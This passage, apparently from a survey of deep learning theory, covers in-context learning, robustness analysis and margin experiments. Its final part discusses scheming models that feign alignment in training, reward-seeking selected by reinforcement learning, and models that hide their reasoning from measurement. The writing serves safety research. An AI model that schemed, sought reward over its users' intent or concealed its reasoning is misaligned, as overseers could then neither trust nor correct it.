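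The sparsity test is weak, since rotating the coordinates in which a model stores its inputs would fill in the zeros without changing what linear attention computes. Order sensitivity rules out an exact match with any algorithm that ignores order, but not an approximate one. The third comparison has a sensible baseline, but fine-tuning on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy on news topics, against 69% with 512 examples, so the comparison was partly between in-context learning and overfitting. Shen and colleagues concluded only that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis, which seems right.

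### Controls

Some evidence from real language models had seemed to support the theory. Dai and colleagues had reported that in-context examples and fine-tuning shift a model's internal activations in similar directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on untrained models with random weights, which can't learn in context at all. These are the similarities between the two shifts in the attention layers' outputs (1 would be a perfect match):

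| Task | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| SST5 (sentiment) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| MR (sentiment) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CB (inference) | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The untrained model did at least as well on four tasks out of five, so the similarity can't be evidence of a learned algorithm. On a second measure, based on changes in the attention weights, the trained model did clearly better on some tasks (0.31 against 0.05 on SST5), so a small possibility of a looser connection remains.

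Deutch and colleagues also found that the original score was misleading in itself. Dai and colleagues had scaled every activation vector to length 1 before subtracting the starting vector. Suppose two unrelated random changes each double the length of the vector z they start from. Scaling then halves the part that equals z, so the subtraction leaves −z/2 in both differences. This gives them a similarity of 0.25, even though the changes are unrelated.

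A more recent result can't fail at all if taken as a test. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt is the same as a small change in the weights of the layer after attention. Let a be the attention output without the context and a + δ the output with it. If the next layer multiplies by W, then

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

gives (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), so the changed weights do the job of the context. In a ten-layer transformer the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. One can also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but Dherin and colleagues note that this form is a matter of algebra, since it fits any sequence of additive updates. It holds for every prompt and even for untrained weights.

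The comparison with real fine-tuning is therefore the informative part of Dherin and colleagues' work, because it could have come out differently. On linear regression, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the fine-tuning updates and reduced the loss at a similar pace. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, which reads its input one item at a time, the updates became erratic and didn't converge.

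Other recent tests suggest that transformers don't learn a standard regression algorithm, even in toy problems. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained a GPT-2-style transformer on regression prompts with 20-dimensional inputs drawn from the same 10-dimensional subspace. Least squares works regardless of which subspace the inputs come from, but the transformer failed on inputs outside the one it had trained on. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that the squared error of transformers stopped improving at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) separates two possible causes. Standard transformers may be unable to express the algorithm precisely, or they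 may be able to express it but fail to learn it.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 real models, using both fine-tuning and in-context learning. Because the models had never seen these languages, earlier training couldn't favour either method. Raw probabilities aren't comparable between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one, so they scored each model on whether it gave grammatical strings higher probability than slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally worked better on new strings from the same language. The two methods assigned similar probabilities to strings while the models had partly learned the language, but diverged as the models became more proficient. This divergence is hard to explain if in-context learning is really a form of fine-tuning.

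The small linear-attention result holds, but nobody has shown that language models learn in context this way. According to *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), it is still unclear from experiments whether training produces gradient descent even in regression tasks.

### From idea to experiment

Diaz-Rodriguez offers a general procedure for such tests, which he summarises as idea, signature and tailored experiment:

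1. State the idea in a sentence or two, with its scope and at least one case in which it might fail.
2. Derive a signature by naming the quantity to measure, how to compute it and what pattern to expect.
3. Measure it where the idea predicts the clearest signal, for instance in a certain layer or phase of training.
4. Vary the setting that should change the pattern, and add a negative control, a variation that should not produce it.
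5. Report the trend, any thresholds, and the failures that narrow the scope.

He asks only that the pattern be visible on average. For example, a theorem about a strict increase can have a signature that usually increases.

His hypothetical example starts from an analysis of a single attention layer, in which attention favours the input's dominant topic more strongly as the input gets longer. A language model's text should therefore resemble its prompt more closely as the prompt grows from 10 to 200 tokens, and a flat or falling trend would refute the idea. The control is a simple recurrent network, which has no attention. In the imagined results, three language models show the trend and the recurrent network doesn't.

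I don't find that control convincing. A longer prompt contains more information about its topic, so any competent model should stay closer to that topic, with or without attention. A simple recurrent network might lack the trend just because it generates poor text. A large recurrent model whose text is about as good as the transformers' would be a better control.

Diaz-Rodriguez notes the objection that researchers can tune a targeted experiment, even unconsciously, until it confirms the explanation they prefer. He replies that explicit signatures and negative controls can make such tests as rigorous as benchmarks. That is true, but in the dispute over in-context learning, critics supplied the negative control, an untrained model. Dziugaite and colleagues' worst-case comparisons and Zhang and Louis's fragility audits at least make the search for failures routine.

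### Deriving the result again

A theorist can also examine an assumption without an experiment, by replacing it and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those simplifications.

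Michael Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, made the method more exact. His main example is a model of predators and prey. Let the prey grow at rate r, the predators die at rate m, and a and b measure how often predators catch prey and how well they turn them into offspring. The populations then balance at

prey = m/(ab), predators = r/a

With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the populations balance at 10 prey and 10 predators (in thousands, say). A pesticide that kills both at an extra rate of 0.2 lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The balance moves to 14 prey and 8 predators, so spraying against a pest can increase its numbers. The balance also shifts towards the prey in other predator–prey models that include extra details, such as a limit on the prey's food.

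On Weisberg's account, one looks for the structure that these models share and concludes that, other things being equal, if a system has this structure, it will show this behaviour. Whether a particular lake or field has the structure is a separate, empirical question.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models isn't evidence about the world. If we knew one of the models was true, anything they all imply would be true too. But if all of them are false, they may agree only because they share a false assumption.

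Deep learning theorists, for example, derived lazy training for fully connected and convolutional networks of various depths. All these derivations used the 1/√n scaling, which turned out to be the decisive assumption, so their agreement was weaker support than it might have seemed.

I think Orzack and Sober are right about agreement, but the method is still useful when the models disagree. The max-margin theorem still holds when single examples replace full batches, and a weaker form holds when homogeneous networks replace linear classifiers. But the theorem fails when Adam replaces gradient descent. A theorist can learn from this, without running an experiment, that the choice of optimiser should be checked in a real network before the batch size.

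### Reasoning about the target

Researchers run many experiments on small networks to learn about large ones. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a circularity in this kind of reasoning. To know that results from the small system apply to the large one, we have to know that the two work in the same way, but if we knew that much about the large system, we might not need to study the small one.

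His solution is to compare only the stages of a mechanism at which the two are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, toxicologists could compare just a few steps in how the liver processes the poison. Humans resembled rats more closely in those steps.

SVRG, the variance-reduction method that Defazio and Bottou tested, is a good candidate for this treatment. An engineer who has seen it succeed on a small network doesn't need to train a large one to the end. The engineer can measure the correlation between stored and current gradients during part of one pass through the data, and give up on SVRG if the correlation is below about 0.83. But this requires a known mechanism, and researchers have no agreed list of stages to compare for generalisation.

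Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim treat the problem mathematically in *External Validity* (2014). They draw a diagram of causes and mark every place where the two settings may differ. The diagram then determines whether a causal effect found in one setting can be calculated for the other. In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common each value of some background factor z is, and

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over z

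Here do(x) means that someone sets x deliberately, and the star marks the new setting. Suppose early stopping lowers the error by 4 percentage points on data sets with noisy labels and not at all on clean ones. In experiments on an equal mix, the average benefit is 2 points. For a company with noisy labels in one in ten of its data sets, the formula gives an average benefit of 0.4 points.

Two restrictions make this hard to use for neural networks. First, the diagram is itself an assumption, and if it fails to mark a difference, the answer is wrong without any warning. Second, the formula can reweight only cases that the original experiments covered, so it doesn't help if the new network is a hundred times larger than any in the experiments and size changes the effect. An engineer then needs a theory of how the effect changes with size, as µP tries to provide for learning rates.

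### A protocol for the margin theorem

The theorem about drift towards the maximum margin is a good one for trying these methods together. Musgrave's three kinds of assumption each suggest a different check. Changing a factor assumed to be negligible should make little difference, while breaking a domain assumption should weaken the effect. For a heuristic assumption, the check is to restore the missing factor and see how much of the effect remains.

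| Assumption | Kind | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training never ends | Negligibility | Plot the weights against the logarithm of the number of steps |
| The steps are small | Negligibility | Halve the learning rate and double the number of steps |
| The classifier can fit every example | Domain | Add contradictory labels |
| There is no weight decay, and the optimiser is plain gradient descent | Domain | Add weight decay, or switch to Adam |
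| The features are fixed | Heuristic | Train the earlier layers too |

I would start with contradictory labels, because they stop a classifier from lowering the loss forever just by scaling up its weights.

One can train an image network on two classes, freeze every layer except the last, and check that a linear classifier can separate the classes using the network's 512 features for 2,000 training images. The experiment then uses three training sets: the original, the original plus copies of 600 of its images with the same labels, and the original plus copies of those 600 with the opposite labels. The same-label copies are the negative control because they add as many examples as the opposite-label copies but leave the max-margin solution ŵ unchanged.

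One can train the last layer on each set with the logistic loss and a small learning rate, and record how far the weights extend in the direction of ŵ. By the theorem, the weights after t steps, w(t), are ŵ log t plus a bounded remainder. Late in training on the first two sets, each tenfold increase in the number of steps should therefore add about 2.3 times the length of ŵ (the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3). A support vector machine gives ŵ in advance, so the prediction has no adjustable constants.

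The weights should stop growing on the third set. If an image has a score of s, its two contradictory copies together add at least |s| to the loss, so large scores mean a large loss. As long as the 600 images span all 512 dimensions, the weights can't grow in any direction without enlarging some of these scores.

With the features frozen, the theorem's assumptions hold, so a wrong result would point to a programming error or too short a run. Training all the layers is the real test. At regular intervals during this training, one can recompute the max-margin direction from the current features of the 1,400 images without copies, and record those images' smallest normalised margin and the angle between the last layer's weights and that direction.

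If the theorem's mechanism causes the drift in the whole network, the margin should grow and the angle shrink in the first two runs, and both should happen much less in the third. Equal drift in all three would count against that explanation, unless the network had kept the scores of the 600 contradictory images near zero while enlarging the others. A flexible network might do this, and one could check by looking at the scores. If the same-label copies changed the drift as much as the contradictory ones, the experiment would have measured the effect of extra examples, not of separability.

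Testing the claim that the drift improves accuracy requires a separate measurement, the error on held-out images in the first run. The third run can't test this claim, because wrong labels can harm accuracy whatever happens to the margin. If the margin grows several-fold after the network has fitted its training data and the held-out error doesn't fall, the result contradicts neither the theorem nor the existence of the drift, but the drift doesn't explain the accuracy. This has already happened once, with Lyu and Li's MNIST network.

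## What can safety arguments take from learning theory?

An engineer who doubts that margin growth improves accuracy can measure the error on held-out images. People who worry about AI safety often can't measure what they want to know, which is how a model will behave in situations that its training and tests didn't include. Some of them use learning theory to work out which solutions training finds or which tendencies it strengthens. Singular learning theory, the counting argument for scheming and a new theory of selection in reinforcement learning all serve this purpose, but some are much easier to check against trained networks than others.

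### Loss against complexity

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) for Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights compute the same function, as in neural networks. After n training examples, the probability of the region around a good solution is proportional to e^(−F), where to leading order

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

L is the loss per example at that solution, and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of how precisely the weights have to be set.

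λ describes the region of nearby weights whose loss is within t of the solution's. As t shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as t^λ. For a single weight with an excess loss of w², the region is 2√t wide, so λ is ½. If the excess loss is w⁴, the region is wider and λ is ¼. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. Since n examples are enough to detect an excess loss of about 1/n, the region they can't rule out has a volume of about n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this volume is the second term of F.

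Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 2:

| Training examples | F for A | F for B | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 123.8 | B, by about 45,000 to 1 |
| 2,325 | 271.3 | 271.3 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,118.4 | A, overwhelmingly |

With little data, Bayesian learning prefers the less accurate solution because its parameters can be less precise. As data accumulate, the preference switches abruptly to the more accurate one, which is called a phase transition in singular learning theory. This matters for safety because such a switch could change how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs while barely changing its loss. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares the field to early steam engineering, where preventing disasters required a scientific understanding of the engines.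 He wants to use the theory to relate a model's training data to its internal structure.

### Simple for whom?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argued that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalise. A low λ means a function is easy to reach with a particular set of weights, but the function could still be complicated. He illustrated this with an overparameterised polynomial. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, wasn't sure that the polynomial had the required property but agreed that some model would.

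For example, a model with one weight, w, could predict bx, where the slope b is 1 + w³. A slope of 0 requires w = −1, where the squared error grows as the square of any change in w, so λ is ½. A slope of 1 requires w = 0, where the error grows as w⁶, so λ is only 1/6. The model therefore favours a slope of 1 over a slope of 0 just because we defined b as 1 + w³.

Murfet replied by separating two puzzles. One is how a model with far more weights than it needs can generalise at all, and he thinks SLT comes close to resolving it. The other is why neural networks in particular do so on the data people care about, and he accepted that the theory is far from an answer. He still thinks it reduces the problem usefully. For one version of the error on new data, Watanabe's theorems give

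error ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss and ν is a second constant that describes fluctuations. The second puzzle then becomes why networks have low values of all three on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was a real reduction, but he would rather study directly how weights map to functions. By the end of the exchange they disagreed about little except which question to work on.

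### Gradient descent and finite data

Engineers don't train networks by Bayesian learning. Skalse doesn't see this as a problem for the theory, because he thinks gradient descent finds roughly what one would get by drawing weights at random until they fit the data. But Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent generalised much better than random sampling, which suggests that this isn't safe to assume. Murfet also sees a larger gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning than Skalse does.

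One commenter on Skalse's post pointed to small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), which sometimes memorise their examples instead of finding the general rule. The commenter thought this could be explained only if gradient descent and Bayesian sampling differ. Another replied that memorising has some probability under Bayesian learning too, so it should happen occasionally. Researchers could settle this by comparing how often each method memorises. In the 2026 discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of SLT predicted that the Bayesian probabilities of regions determine much of what gradient descent does, but said that the work to show this has yet to be done.

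The second objection is that the formula drops terms that are negligible only when n is large enough. One is a constant that depends on the overall size of each region. If two regions differ in width by 1% in each of 100,000 directions, F changes by about 995. A difference of 50 in λ changes F by only 691 at a million examples, so the neglected constant would determine which solution is favored. Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues more generally that, with finite data, errors in the approximation could be exponentially large in something like the number of weights.

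A defender of the theory argued in the 2026 discussion that approximations throughout applied mathematics drop such terms and still work well, and that only experiments can show when the formula is accurate. A critic replied that theorists can also work this out in some cases, and guessed that networks usually start to generalise before there is enough data for the leading terms to dominate. Murfet had earlier reported that the formula worked surprisingly well with fairly little data in a toy model. This is reasonable evidence for the toy model, but the critic was concerned about networks with far more weights than examples.

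### Estimating the learning coefficient

Researchers can at least try to measure λ in a trained network. They sample weights near the trained ones, with a probability proportional to e^(−nβL), where β is 1/log n, and compute

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

A direction in which the loss is quadratic adds ½ to the estimate, and a flat direction adds nothing, as the theory requires.

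*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the local geometry of the loss to follow small transformers through training. Carroll, a member of the team, reports in a summary that in-context learning emerged in discrete, interpretable stages. Researchers can use the method without knowing in advance what the model is learning, which would be valuable for detecting an unexpected change.

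It doesn't show whether the change is dangerous, though. Two models with the same λ could pursue different goals. The critic in the 2026 discussion also suspected that the estimates may be far from the true coefficient. An inaccurate estimate could still work as a signature if it reliably changed when a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs changed. Testing that would require models in which researchers had deliberately produced such changes in behaviour.

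### The counting argument for scheming

A schemer is a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out an argument for expecting schemers that requires no measurement. A model that does well in training because it wants what its developers want must have fairly specific goals. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well for now. More possible schemers than aligned models would therefore do well in training, so training is more likely to produce a schemer.

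Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version of the argument. He reasoned that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would not lead to it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalise. If 20 new images each belong to one of two classes, there are 1,048,576 ways to label them, and only one is entirely right. A network that fits its training data could produce any of these labellings, so by counting we should expect it to do no better than chance. The random-label experiments showed that networks are flexible enough to learn bad labellings, yet trained networks usually generalise well. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting provides no reason to expect scheming, and that we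 should give scheming a very low probability.

Their reply is effective against the strict argument, which gives every possible goal the same probability. Evan Hubinger, who had made an earlier counting argument, answered that one should count the ways to implement a behaviour instead of the behaviours themselves. Skalse uses a measure of this kind to explain generalisation. He estimates that randomly chosen weights compute a function f with probability about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of f.

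Under that measure, the number of alternatives no longer matters. An arbitrary labelling of 20 images takes 20 bits to write down, so each of the 2²⁰ labellings has a weight of 2^(−20), and together they weigh about as much as a single solution. But the overfitted solutions also need machinery to store the exceptions. If that machinery takes c bits, their combined weight is about 2^(−c) times that of the solution that generalises.

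The same thing happens with goals. If no goal's description is the beginning of another's, the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, however many there are. Let s be the number of bits needed for the reasoning that turns a long-term goal into scheming, and a the number needed to specify the developers' intended goal. Schemers then have a total weight of at most 2^(−s), and the aligned model has a weight of 2^(−a). If s is 20 and a is 30, schemers could be up to 1,024 times more probable than the aligned model. If s is 30 and a is 20, the aligned model is at least 1,024 times more probable.

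Nobody has measured s or a, and both depend on what the network learned earlier. A language model trained on a great deal of text about what people want may need few extra bits to aim for it. The 2^(−K) measure is also uncertain. A commenter on Skalse's post derived it only as an upper limit, up to a constant factor, and noted that polynomial models satisfy the same limit but can generalise poorly.

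### What good generalisation leaves open

Belrose and Pope's comparison with overfitting also has a weakness. An overfitted network makes mistakes on held-out data, so we can test for overfitting, and we have found that training usually avoids it. A schemer would do well on held-out data, because it behaves well whenever it might be under test. Neural networks do well on new photographs, which is strong evidence that training does not weight all functions equally, but hardly any evidence about whether a well-behaved model is aligned or scheming. Belrose and Pope have refuted an argument for scheming, but the low probability they assign to scheming needs further support.

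Some of that support could come from how training works. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares schemers with models that directly pursue whatever leads training to select them, such as reward. Both have a single goal that applies everywhere, which training might favour. But a schemer also has to work out that seeking reward serves its long-term goal, and to stop seeking reward if it doesn't. If training never exercises this extra reasoning, the model might lose it and simply seek reward. A count of solutions can't represent this effect, because it depends on which parts of a model get used during training.

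### Selection during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

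Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. If training consists of 10,000 attempts in one environment, a trick that works only there can be practiced on all 10,000. If the attempts are split evenly across 100 environments, each local trick can be practiced on only 100, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be practiced on all 10,000.

*Physics of RL*, a separate and earlier post, turns this intuition into a toy model. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. In the simplest case, if p is the share that do, then

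dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards with and without such reasoning. If R₁ is 0.6 and R₀ is 0.5, p grows from 1% to 50% in 46 units of time, and from 0.01% in 92. Even a very rare habit can therefore take over if its advantage lasts.

The advantage may not last, because the model also gets better at each task without thinking about reward. Suppose that in a single environment it improves this way so quickly that the odds of reward-seeking grow only by a factor of 1.65. Reward-seeking that starts at 0.01% then ends at less than 0.02%. Suppose instead that the model trains on 100 such environments, and a fifth of the selection for reward-seeking in each carries over to every other. Reward-seeking then spreads 20.8 times as fast, and if the task-specific skills don't carry over, it ends at about 77%.

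*Physics of RL* finds that varied training favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the skills that compete with it. A commenter observed that arithmetic also transfers widely without being reward-seeking. The same might be true of trying to do what the user asked, so it isn't obvious that varied training favours reward-seeking over this more desirable general strategy.

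### Testing the selection theory

The toy model makes several assumptions that its author considers unrealistic. Getting better at a task in one way doesn't help the model do it in the other, the effects of different environments simply add up, and every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking. These are heuristic assumptions in Musgrave's sense, and the post describes experiments that could show which of them matter:

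1. Train language models so that reasoning about reward gives them a known advantage on certain tasks, and make such reasoning common enough to study.
2. Run RL on one environment at a time, and check whether the habit spreads along the predicted S-shaped curve and faster when the advantage is larger.
3. Measure how much the habit and the skills carry over to other environments.
4. Train on several environments at once, and see whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting frequency.

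Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified the decomposition in Apollo Research's framework across RL pipelines and models. This tests whether the measured pressures account for changes in a trait. Testing the prediction about variety also requires comparing runs that use the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments. The tasks should be similarly difficult across runs, because otherwise a difference in reward-seeking could come from how easy the local tricks were to learn.

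Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of RL and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

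This result is consistent with the selection theory, which predicts that the outcome depends on the training. Olmo's RL may have been too short or too uniform, or reward-seeking may have given it no advantage. But the two results provide little support for the theory if it only explains them afterwards. Testing it would require measuring how varied the environments are and how much advantage reward-seeking gives, then predicting which model will side with its grader.

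### From measurements to safety claims

Simon and colleagues argue that theory could support safety work by identifying the variables and mechanisms that regulators and developers need in order to describe and control large models. By that standard, the three approaches are at very different stages:

| Approach | What someone would measure | Can they do it now? | What a safety argument still needs |
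|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | The learning coefficient λ | Yes, approximately, in small transformers | A link between changes in λ and dangerous behaviour |
| Counting argument | The share of solutions that are schemers | No | A justified measure over solutions, and a way to recognise a schemer |
| Trait selection | How common a trait is, and the pressures on it | Yes, for traits that show in a model's attempts | Evidence that the trait predicts behaviour outside training |

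The selection theory is currently the most useful of the three to developers because it concerns something they can change. If a small run shows that a set of environments strongly rewards reasoning about the grader, the developer can alter those environments before starting the large run. But measuring how often such reasoning occurs depends on recognising it. If a model learns to hide the reasoning, its attempts will look like those of a model that does none, and the measured frequency will fall even if the reasoning is becoming more common.
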